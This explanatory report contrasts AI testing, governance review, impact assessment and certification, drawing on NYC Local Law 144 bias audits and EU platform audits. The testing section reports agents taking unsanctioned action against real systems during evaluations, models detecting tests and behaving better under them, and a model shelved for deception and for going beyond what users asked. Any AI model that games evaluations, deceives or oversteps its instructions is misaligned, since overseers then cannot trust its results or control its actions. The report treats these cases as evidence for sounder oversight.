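# AI system testing, governance review, impact assessment and certification: how they differ and how to choose between them

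## What are the four exercises, and why are they so often confused?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) face a growing number of requests from customers, regulators, insurers, investors and their own boards to show that their systems work, are managed responsibly and comply with the law. Those asking usually want an "audit", an "assessment", "assurance" or "certification", often without choosing the term carefully. These words are used for four different exercises.

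System testing measures how an AI model or system behaves under stated conditions. Governance review examines the policies, roles, decisions and records by which an organisation manages its AI, to determine whether it does so properly. Impact assessment identifies whom a particular use of a system may affect, how it may affect them, and what the organisation will do about it. Certification is narrower in scope. It is a formal statement by an independent body that a named object meets specified requirements.

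The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) gives an illustrative case of a company that uses an AI system to sift job applications. An outside auditor tests the system by measuring the outcomes of the sifting and finds that applicants from one area get through more often than the rest. A governance review of the same company would examine who approved the tool, who had the authority to stop it and whether anyone keeps a record of complaints. An impact assessment would start with the applicants, examining which of them stand to lose an interview and how they could appeal. A certificate might cover the sifting product or the company's way of managing AI in general, and a reader would have to check its scope to know which.

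### The parts of any such exercise

All four have an object, criteria, evidence, a conclusion and a person who relies on that conclusion.

The object is the thing examined, and the criteria are the requirements or thresholds used to judge it. *AI assessments*, a 2025 policy paper by the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) and the accountancy firm EY, asks for criteria that are relevant, objective, measurable and complete. "Fairness" alone does not meet this standard, because two assessors can interpret it differently and both be right. Criteria also need to be agreed, according to the UK guidance, because "without standards we have advice, not assurance". That is slightly too strict for impact assessment, which the same guidance counts as an assurance technique even though it often begins as an open inquiry without fixed thresholds.

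Evidence can be recorded outputs, technical documents, minutes of meetings or interviews with staff. The conclusion may be a number, a list of findings, an opinion or a certificate. ACCA and EY note that some assessments end in an explicit opinion while others only summarise the procedures performed. Anyone who mistakes such a summary for an opinion will wrongly believe that an expert has vouched for the system. Financial auditing has a similar problem, in that the public takes an audit to guarantee that there is no fraud, while the auditor works to a more limited mandate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable AI, lists this problem in its glossary as the "expectations gap".

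### Model, system and organisation

The object is the easiest of these parts to leave vague. *Glossary of Terms* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), defines an AI model as a component that uses computational or statistical techniques to produce outputs from inputs. An AI system is the product or tool built around one or more models. The UK guidance gives GPT-4 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as the system that used it. A system also has an operational context, which is the people, decisions and procedures that surround it in a particular organisation.

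A finding about a model cannot be assumed to hold for the system or organization that uses it. A model may rank job applications sensibly, but the system may show recruiters only the top ten, and nobody at the company may ever read the others. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the whole by one part. Current practice makes this mistake easy to make. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a 2025 count by Rismani and colleagues in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

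The organisation is different again because it consists of people and procedures and has no outputs to sample. Certification can cover a wider range of things. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the former international association of accreditation bodies, says a certificate may cover products, processes, systems or persons. "Certified" in an advertisement could therefore refer to the software, the firm or an employee who passed a course.

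The table describes the usual case for each exercise.

| Exercise | Question | Object | Criteria | Typical evidence | Output | Usual user | How quickly the result goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System testing | How does it behave? | A model or a system | Benchmarks or thresholds; sometimes none, when testers are hunting for failures | Outputs recorded under stated conditions | A rate or a list of failures | Developers, buyers, safety teams | Fast: a new version, new settings or new kinds of input can overtake it |
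| Governance review | Is it managed properly? | An organisation's processes | Internal policies, a standard or the law | Policies, minutes, logs, interviews | Findings about the organisation | Boards, regulators, business customers | More slowly, unless staff, policies or products change |
| Impact assessment | What could its use do to people? | A particular use of a system | Often open at the start; rights and legal duties | Description of the use, consultation, test results | A reasoned account with planned safeguards | Whoever decides whether to go ahead | When the use changes, or the people it reaches |
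| Certification | Does it meet stated requirements? | A named product, process, management system or person | A published standard or scheme | Test reports, inspections, audits | A certificate with a scope and usually an expiry date | Customers, regulators, trading partners | On the expiry date, or sooner if the object changes |

The last column needs some care. ACCA and EY warn that model drift, a change in a model's results over time, can leave an assessment outdated and misleading even though nobody has decided to change anything. *Frontier AI Auditing* extends the warning to organisations, or at least to frontier AI companies, which keep adding products and giving models more autonomy. Because such changes can happen before a certificate expires, the paper proposes certificates that would lapse into a lower status, or trigger a review, as soon as a material change occurs.

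### Where the confusion comes from

The exercises are confused partly because their vocabulary comes from several older fields. *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, traces audit to the checking of financial statements, impact assessment to public policy and social science, and certification to goods such as food, medicines and electrical equipment, where it has typically been applied. Each term came with a different assumption about who does the work: an outside reviewer for an audit, an independent body for a certificate, but often the organisation running the programme for an impact assessment.

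AI has brought these trades into one market. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimated that 524 firms were supplying AI assurance in the country, some selling advice on procedures and others selling technical tools. It also cited a regulators' study in which larger providers tended to offer audits of the full lifecycle, while smaller ones tended to offer "hands-off governance audits". Two quotes for an audit could therefore be for different exercises.

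Official lists help less than one might hope. DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* names eight. The department does not sort them, but the four questions do so fairly well:

- How does it behave? Performance testing measures a system against quantitative requirements set beforehand, and bias audit looks for unfair bias in its inputs and outputs. Formal verification sits nearest to these, though it uses mathematical methods to establish that a system satisfies a requirement.
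- Is it managed properly? Compliance audit reviews a company's adherence to internal policies, outside regulations or the law.
- What could its use do to people? Impact assessment anticipates effects on equality, human rights, data protection, the environment and so on. Impact evaluation looks back at the effects once the system is in use.
- Does it meet stated requirements? Conformity assessment gives assurance that a product, service or system meets the expectations specified or claimed for it before it enters the market. Certification is an independent body's attestation that something has met objective standards.

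The list includes both whole processes and their parts. DSIT defines conformity assessment as including testing, inspection and certification. Yet the accompanying table of lifecycle stages marks certification as usable from data gathering onwards, and conformity assessment only later, from modelling and design. The UK's introductory guidance is also inconsistent. Its table of examples assigns an algorithmic impact assessment to an accredited conformity assessment body but, one row down, describes the measure as "(self) assessment" against a proprietary framework or toolkit. These are small slips, but they occur in documents that the government wrote to explain the terms.

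ACCA and EY found that the policy texts they surveyed sometimes used "assurance", "audits", "benchmark testing", "certification", "conformity assessments" and "verifications" interchangeably. ACCA and EY call all of these "AI assessments" and sort them into three types. Governance assessments determine whether an organisation has suitable policies, processes and personnel. Conformity assessments determine whether a system complies with laws, regulations, standards or other requirements. Performance assessments measure how well a system carries out its core functions, including its accuracy, reliability and non-discrimination.

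Governance and performance in this scheme correspond closely to governance review and system testing, but conformity is broader than certification. ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for conformity assessment, defines certification as attestation by a third party. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary page from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces this definition. The standard calls an organisation's attestation of its own conformity a "declaration", as the companion page, Gaia-X's *Attestation*, records. A company can therefore properly complete a conformity assessment without receiving a certificate.

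None of the three categories is specifically for impact assessment. A governance assessment could check whether a company carries out impact assessments, and a conformity assessment could check whether the law required one and the company complied, but neither would examine what may happen to the people the system affects. ACCA and EY acknowledge that their categories overlap. In their example, an assessment of an organisation's AI management system against the standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers both governance and conformity.

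It matters who drew up the scheme, because an accountancy firm has an interest in how people define the services it sells. EY sells assurance services, and its global vice chair for assurance writes in the foreword that EY teams already assess AI systems. The head of the International Federation of Accountants, which collaborated on the paper, adds that accountants are already equipped for such work. The three types suit a professional who compares a subject with settled criteria and signs a conclusion, and the appendix puts forward ISAE 3000, an existing international standard for assurance engagements, as a method. Impact assessment, an open inquiry that an organisation mostly conducts for itself, fits that business less well. This does not make the categories wrong, and the admission of overlap counts in the paper's favour, but it is a reason not to read the missing fourth type as a judgement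 that impact assessment matters less.

### Which words people in business use

The most direct evidence about usage comes from *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024), a study by the research firm DG Cities for the UK government. The firm surveyed 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries and interviewed 30 leaders in finance, human resources, and connected and autonomous vehicles.

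When asked for the best name for the processes that make sure AI works as intended, 30% of respondents chose "AI governance", 20% "AI quality assurance" and 13% "AI risk management". Only 10% chose "AI assurance", the government's own term. Reported use also varied by industry. In manufacturing, 21% of respondents reported using "AI assurance", compared with 10% in financial services. For "AI risk management", the figures were 30% in financial services and 16% in media, marketing and public relations, where 44% said they did not know. One interviewee from a bank called "AI assurance" too woolly and preferred a term that fitted the risk management the bank was already doing.

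Familiarity with particular techniques showed the same pattern. Nearly everyone said they knew of risk assessment (98%), performance testing (94%) and compliance audit (94%). Fewer knew of bias audit (62%) and conformity assessment (61%), and fewer still knew of model cards, which are short published descriptions of a model (37%), or red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail (35%). People could say they knew a term without understanding it well. Houghton and King connect the high scores with established business processes, which seems right. A manager who knows compliance audits from finance will recognise the phrase, and may then expect an AI audit to work in the same way.

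Half of the respondents said that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" had different meanings. Their explanations did not always match the official ones. One described an audit as a form of third-party testing. Another placed testing before a tool's release and audit after it, but in DSIT's lifecycle table, performance testing continues through live operation and compliance audit starts at the scoping stage.

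### "Audit" and "assurance"

"Audit" is the most ambiguous of these terms. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit observed in 2021 that people were using it for two very different activities. In a compliance audit, which comes from financial auditing, an outsider checks an organisation's records and conduct against rules, as the UK's tax and data protection authorities do. In a bias audit, which comes from research on discrimination, the auditor submits inputs to a system and observes the outputs. The inputs might be two equally good résumés, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name. In the terms of the table, a compliance audit is usually a governance review and a bias audit is a system test. A company could pass a compliance audit while using a tool that treats the two résumés differently.

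Governments also disagree about who may conduct an audit. NTIA reserves "audit" for independent evaluations, while acknowledging that organisations can audit themselves. The Australian Government's *Terms and definitions* includes both internal and external evaluations, so an in-house check counts as an AI audit under its definition but not under NTIA's. Standards specialists may mean something different again, since the auditing guidelines that ISO (2026), the international standards body, issued in May 2026 deal mainly with management systems, the connected policies and processes an organisation uses to pursue its objectives.

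Researchers have tried to make the word "audit" more precise by adding adjectives. *Audit Cards* (2025) distinguishes model, governance and application audits, and allows the evaluation inside a model audit to be internal or external. Davis and colleagues instead declined to prescribe a meaning when they reviewed the literature on audits of how AI components work together. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58, nearly two-thirds of which conceptualised or proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. For comparison, they describe aerospace, where audits require external auditors, a traceable process under a standard, and evidence gathered at the same level as the requirement, so that a claim about the whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft. Much of what is called AI auditing does not meet these conditions.

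"Assurance" is a broader term, but its meaning is hardly more settled. In UK usage it is the activity of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system deserves trust. NTIA uses it for the result of such activity, a justified confidence that the system operates as claimed. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from audit. In that paper's usage, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to determine what is wrong, while assurance also covers the process behind those outcomes, runs throughout the system's life and aims at improvement. The paper acknowledges that other researchers use "audit" for much of what it calls assurance. This is a proposed usage, and a contract or statute may not follow it.

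Uses of the word "audit" share the idea of a systematic examination of evidence against criteria, but they differ in what is examined and whose criteria apply. Of two laws in ACCA and EY's survey, one uses the word for measuring a tool's results and the other for checking a company's compliance. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a "bias audit" of automated hiring tools, in which an independent party calculates selection or scoring rates for groups defined by race, ethnicity or sex. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires "independent audits" of very large online platforms, which verify that each platform meets its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess systemic risks every year.

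## What does testing an AI system establish, and what does it leave open?

A test shows how often one version of a system did one thing, on a chosen set of cases, under recorded conditions. Any claim about other cases or later versions is an inference from that result, and its strength depends mostly on how the testers set up the test.

### The steps of a test

The company from the previous section, which uses an AI system to screen job applications, might worry that the system rejects applicants who could do the job. A test for this would work as follows.

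1. Choose the property. "Does it work?" is too broad. "Does it reject people who meet every advertised requirement?" is a question with an answer.
2. Define the measure. Here it is the number of qualified applicants the tool rejects, divided by the number of qualified applicants it sees. Somebody has to decide who counts as qualified, and the result can be no better than that judgement.
3. Fix the version and the conditions. The testers write down which model they used, its instructions and settings, and what other software it could reach. Many models can answer the same input differently on different occasions, so the number of repeats belongs in the record too.
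4. Choose the cases. A random sample of last year's applications supports a claim about applications like last year's. Cases that the testers made up support a claim about made-up cases.
5. Run the system and keep every output, including crashes and blank answers. Dropping those flatters the tool.
6. Count the failures.
7. State the uncertainty, which depends heavily on the number of cases.
8. Compare the result with a threshold set beforehand.

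In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) asks assessors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version they examined, and to define the range of acceptable results before they start. If a company sets the limit after measuring a 4% failure rate, pressure to launch on schedule will make it easy to decide that 5% is acceptable.

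Test conditions have become harder to keep fixed with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers each published accounts of agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs, which suggests some test environments were less closed than the testers intended.

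### Benchmarks, red teams, field trials and bias tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Because every system gets the same tasks, a buyer can compare two products, or a developer two versions, at little cost. However, the benchmark's designer chooses the tasks, and they may have little to do with the buyer's work.

Red teaming finds failures and records the inputs that produced them. Bogen points out that people commission it for two purposes. Some want to discover unforeseen harms, which calls for a broad group of testers who are free to explore realistic scenarios. Others want to know whether a particular safeguard works, which may call for specialists and a fixed protocol. In both cases, the number of failures found is usually not a failure rate. Ten failures might have taken an expert a week of contrived prompting, or ordinary users might run into them every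 day. A short list could mean that the system is robust or that the testers ran out of time.

In a field trial, people use the system in real or realistic work, and the testers compare results with and without it. For the sifting tool, they might report how many good candidates reached an interview in each case. This comes closest to what most organisations want to know. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, distinguish outputs, such as benchmark scores and refusal rates, from outcomes, the effects of a deployed system on people and institutions over time, and argue that current evaluation almost always measures only outputs. They argue for a new kind of certification, so they have a reason to stress the gap, but the distinction is sound. Field trials are slow, and the developer may replace the tested version before the trial ends. They also measure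 only the outcomes somebody thought to record, so an impact assessment is needed to examine wider effects on people.

Bias tests compare how a system treats different groups, using either matched synthetic profiles or results from real people. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on language models, swaps the names on synthetic profiles, much like the résumé test described earlier. It also checks whether a profile given the same decision as its match received a lower score. Its developers describe it as a screen for use before deployment, distinct from a compliance audit, which calculates results for the deployer's real applicants, borrowers or patients. Swapping names can identify a cause of unequal treatment but can't show what happened to the people who actually applied. That requires figures from real applicants, which record who got through without explaining why.

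### What a thousand clean trials show

Suppose the company runs its sifting tool on 1,000 qualified applications and the tool rejects none of them. Reporting a failure rate of zero would be a mistake, because a tool with a small failure rate can easily process 1,000 applications without a failure.

Let *p* be the true failure rate. The chance that the tool handles one case correctly is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it handles 1,000 independent cases correctly is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

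(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

If a system wrongly rejected more than 0.3% of qualified applications, a test on 1,000 of them would have less than a one in twenty chance of showing no wrongful rejections. So a test that shows none gives fairly good grounds for thinking the rate is below 0.3%, but no grounds for thinking it is zero. At 0.3%, a platform that handled a million qualified applications would wrongly reject about 3,000 of them.

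When a test run has no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is approximately three divided by the number of trials. Strong claims therefore require many trials. If the company had set its threshold at one failure in a thousand, its 1,000 clean cases would not have been enough, and it would have needed about 3,000. A threshold of one in a million would require about three million. One failure in the original 1,000 cases would raise the upper bound to about 0.47%.

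The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and the test cases are representative, and both assumptions are easy to violate. If the testers ran each of 100 applications ten times, and the tool nearly always gave the same answer for the same application, they would have close to 100 independent trials, with an upper bound near 3%. Test cases are representative if they come from the same mix as the cases the system will handle in use. Running more trials doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample.

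### The bias audit under Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented example of a legally required AI test. It applies when an employer or employment agency uses an automated tool to replace or "substantially assist" human discretion in screening people for jobs or promotion. The tool must have had a bias audit within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

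The central measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 20% of the applicants in one group and 30% of those in the most selected group, the first group's impact ratio is 20/30, or 0.67. For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. The auditor must also calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity.

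The law sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit finds an impact ratio of 0.67 has complied as fully as one whose audit finds 0.97, provided that both publish their results. The official material collected in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) includes guidance from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, telling employers that the law does not require any specific action based on the results. In one worked example in the department's rules, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", and the example ends with the completed tables, without any further step.

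Other laws do prohibit discrimination, and a low impact ratio may cause an employer trouble under them. US enforcement agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, which is an impact ratio below 0.8. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it.

The rules also do not require auditors to state any uncertainty. In another of the department's worked tables, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for an impact ratio of 0.789, which is below the four-fifths line. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been about 0.90, well above the line. Because this group makes up less than 2% of the data, an auditor may leave it out of the ratio calculations, but must justify doing so and still publish the group's numbers.

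Auditors also have considerable freedom in choosing data. They must use records of the tool's real use, but may use test data if there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit. The department has set no requirements for statistical significance or the quality of test data.

*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), which draws on a bias-audit vendor's experience, accepts that the impact ratio is practical because it can be calculated without knowing who was truly qualified. For the same reason, even a well-measured ratio of 1 does not guarantee fair treatment. Choosing candidates by lottery would give every group a ratio close to 1 in a large enough sample, but it would not help find good candidates.

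### What happened when the city required it

In an early check of compliance, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for the audit report and applicant notice that the law requires (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The 95% of these employers for whom no audit was found were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool. Others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other criterion or can overrule a human conclusion. One employer could therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether one was required.

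Nearly all the published audits in the study reported favorable impact ratios, above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest that employer discretion may explain this, which is plausible given the incentives. They put the theoretical maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case built on a published audit could cost much more. An employer with a bad result has a reason to keep it private, so published audits are a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

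*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) draws on a larger collection. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding every public audit they could from July 2023, when enforcement began, to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city keeps no central register, and some employers or auditors had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

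Gerchick and colleagues' most serious finding concerns applicants whose sex or race the employer did not know. Auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios, and the study found that many tools could be violating the four-fifths rule, depending on who the missing applicants were. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. If another 20 rejected applicants left the question about sex blank and all of them were women, the women's selection rate falls to 40 in 120 and the ratio to 0.67. This is the worst case, and the missing data could equally raise the ratio. Readers of the published summary cannot tell which is true, and the department does not allow auditors to infer people's sex or race.

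DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the state comptroller's December 2025 audit of the law's enforcement, which covered July 2023 to June 2025 and judged enforcement "ineffective". The department that enforces the law relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached it. The department reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential violations. Those violations had not been proved, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to differences in judgement.

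The department agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that the department will enforce the law more aggressively in general, with more money and staff. It is not yet clear whether this will extend to hiring tools. None of this evidence shows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not know, because the law requires employers to disclose so little.

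### When the result stops applying

The New York audits also show how test cases can differ from real use. An employer adopting a tool for the first time may rely on an audit of data from other employers, who may have hired for different kinds of jobs. A tool might treat men and women equally when screening warehouse applications but much less equally when screening engineering applications, and a combined figure could hide the difference. Gerchick and colleagues criticise this kind of opaque aggregation, along with questionable uses of test data and measures that do not match how employers use the tools. If recruiters see only the top ten applications, as in the earlier example, the share of a group scoring above the median has little bearing on who gets an interview.

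The gap between model and system affects both these audits and benchmarks. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, observe that the New York rules leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole decision process around it or part of that process. *AgentFairBench* calls the model once in each condition, so it can detect that a disparity changed when the model was asked to deliberate, but cannot trace a disparity to one step in a longer process.

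AI systems also change between versions, and their documentation often does not reflect this. A New York employer can rely on an audit for a year. The published summary must give the date the employer began using the tool, but the rules do not require a version number, so readers may be unable to tell whether the audited version is still the one in use. Some developers partly address this problem by repeating old tests. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes rerunning jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from earlier testing periods to make sure that the new model resists them. Repeating tests catches known failures that return but misses new ones, including those caused by model drift.

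Recent models can sometimes recognise a test, which limits what testing can establish. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that as the most advanced systems grow more capable, they become better at detecting evaluations and adjusting their behaviour. They cite METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for the view that capability testing before release is no longer enough by itself to hold developers to account. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its results don't represent how it behaves in real use and make it look safer than it is.

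Suppose a model passes 1,000 trials, but recognises 900 of them as tests and would never misbehave in those. Only the other 100 show how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on its failure rate in real use is therefore about 3%, or up to about 30,000 failures in a million uses, which is ten times the figure that the testers would report. The testers would not know how many trials the model had recognised, so they could not correct the figure. Running more trials of the same kind would lower the reported bound without fixing the error.

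More realistic test cases help, and so does monitoring the model as it works. OpenAI's overview lists monitoring everything the model does, including its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering. Outside evaluators may not be able to see all of this, which is a separate problem. For high-stakes systems, a clean test result before release now seems to be a reason to begin using the system cautiously and keep checking it.

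### Somebody has to act on the result

A test result does not by itself lead to any consequences. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes seven stages of AI auditing, which Ojewale and colleagues developed from interviews with experts and a review of 435 tools. Analysing performance is the fifth stage, followed by communicating the results and pressing for change. Kun argues that there is no accountability without the possibility of a sanction. By that standard the New York law is weak, because it penalises employers for failing to audit or publish but lets them decide what to do about the results.

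Tests have more effect when an organisation decides beforehand how it will respond to a bad result. OpenAI describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that comes before internal use of a model, where alignment means, roughly, that the model does what its developers and users intend, without deceiving them or exceeding its instructions. In August 2026 the company also acted on an inconclusive result. Axios, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), reported that after internal tests OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, so it expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI chose to treat this uncertainty as a reason for caution, but another company might have gone ahead after the same result.

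The following month OpenAI went further with a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back.

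After these findings, OpenAI could still have released Astra with restrictions, delayed it for more training or decided that its bar was too strict. It had described the model as state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity and science, so somebody had to judge whether those strengths outweighed the alignment failures. OpenAI set the bar, ran its own safety tests and took the commercial loss from shelving the model.

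Public bodies that test AI seldom have the authority to act on what they find. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most advanced models. As of July 2026, almost none of their evaluation bodies had that authority, and no jurisdiction in the sample other than the EU had placed a binding evaluation duty on a model's developer.

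## What does a governance review examine, and what can it say about the system itself?

Governance reviewers use an organisation's records and what its staff say to establish whether people in authority saw an AI system's test results and acted on them, which outsiders can seldom tell. But reviewers can't determine how the system behaves from minutes and policies.

### From criteria to corrections

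Suppose the board of the company with the sifting tool orders a review. The reviewers first settle the criteria, which may come from the company's own policy, a published framework such as ISO/IEC 42001, or a law. This choice has a large effect on the outcome. A company can easily comply with an undemanding policy, so a good result against internal policy alone may mean very little. Laws are harder for a company to weaken, but they are often vague. If a law requires "appropriate" human oversight, the reviewers have to turn that into something they can check, such as whether a named manager reads complaints about the tool every month.

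The reviewers then request documents, including the company's list of AI systems, minutes of the meetings where they were approved, test reports and complaints. They interview the recruiters who use the tool, the engineers who update it and the manager who can switch it off. The policy giving the manager this authority is of little use if she doesn't know she has it.

Next they sample real decisions and trace each one through the records. Suppose the company released 40 updates to the tool last year, four of them without the required approval. A random sample of ten updates would miss all four about 30% of the time. With only 40 updates, it would be better to check them all.

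The kind of evidence also matters. *Beyond the Checkbox*, a study of platform audits by Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), lists five techniques that auditors use under the assurance standard ISAE 3000. Inspection means examining records, settings or samples of code. Observation means watching a procedure being carried out, and inquiry means asking people who know about it. Confirmation means getting corroboration from a third party, and re-performance means repeating the procedure independently. If a manager tells a reviewer that she checks every release, that is evidence from inquiry, which is weak by itself. The reviewer gets much better evidence by re-performing the check, using the old test reports to work out which releases should have passed.

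Finally, the reviewers grade their findings by severity and agree on corrections with management. A missing signature on a spelling fix is minor, while releasing a version that failed its bias test is serious. Each correction needs an owner and a deadline, and someone has to check later that it was made.

### A control on paper and in practice

A control is a rule or step meant to prevent a problem or catch it early. Reviewers need to know whether it would work if people followed it (its design) and whether people did follow it (its operation).

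The company's policy might forbid any new version of the sifting tool from going live until the head of recruitment has read the bias test results and signed a release form. This is a reasonable design, as long as she can refuse to sign. The reviewers then compare the date on each form with the release date. If she signed three of ten forms after the release, the company had a sensible control but did not follow it for those three releases. She might also sign every form on time, but if the form has no place for the test results, the control could not have caught a biased version even though everyone followed it.

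Reviewers can judge much of a governance process's design by reading the policy, but to judge how it operates they need dated records covering a period of time. A signature, even a timely one, does not show that the reviewer examined the evidence. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 122 studies on accountability for applications built on language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence. It reports repeated warnings in the literature that human review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to check or the system's output is fluent enough. Signs of substantive review include written questions, requests for more tests and releases sent back for changes.

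### Narrow and broad auditing

Jakob Mökander distinguishes narrow auditing, which examines a system's outputs, from broad auditing, which examines the processes an organisation uses to build and manage the system. Narrow auditing is a form of system testing, and broad auditing is close to governance review. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes his general definition of auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with predefined standards, regulations or norms. This definition covers both kinds of auditing because the "entity" can be a piece of software or the company that sells it.

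In 2020, Deborah Raji and colleagues designed an early and influential method of process auditing for a company's own staff to use before releasing a product. It has five stages: scoping, mapping, artefact collection, testing and reflection. The audit team settles what the product is for and which principles apply, identifies and interviews the people involved, and gathers the documents that record how they built it. The team then tests the system itself, weighs the results and plans what to fix. The method's main weakness is that the company audits itself, and Verma and colleagues note that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders.

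Some outside firms review a company's processes without testing its systems. The audits that the European Union requires of large online platforms show how much difference testing makes.

### The yearly audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must undergo an independent audit every year at its own expense, as Google (2025) explains in a report responding to its audits. Much of what the auditors examine depends on AI, including the recommender systems that choose what each user sees. The Act is also starting to cover AI companies. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest services, added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026.

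According to *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), auditors check a platform's risk assessments and countermeasures, transparency reports, content moderation resources, recommender systems and advertising, along with any voluntary commitments it has made under the Act's codes of conduct. Zornetta compares this with bank auditing, in which auditors examine procedures for monitoring suspicious activity instead of reviewing every transaction. Auditing processes makes sense because nobody could recheck every decision a large platform makes. But platform auditors don't have standards developed over decades, as financial auditors do.

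The auditor grades each obligation "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Article 37(4), which *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces, requires recommendations and a timeframe for compliance whenever the overall opinion is not positive.

In the first round of Digital Services Act (DSA) audits, published in late 2024, auditors assessed 19 services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that 18 of the 19 services received negative reports. The exception was Wikipedia, whose report contained no negative conclusions. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the 23 services covered in the second round. It counts 19 negative opinions, one positive opinion with comments for Snapchat, and one fully positive opinion for the adult site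 Stripchat. It treats Facebook and Instagram separately.

A service can receive a negative report while meeting most of its obligations, so these totals sound worse than they are. The audit report that Google (2025) published for its Play app store uses the label "negative – except for" for partial compliance, even when Google had already fixed the problem.

### What the platform auditors checked

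Auditors graded platforms much more favourably on the DSA's most open-ended duties. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to identify, assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights and public health. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that most conclusions on these duties were positive or positive with comments. Auditors had largely limited themselves to procedure, checking whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risks, linked those risks to countermeasures and kept the right paperwork.

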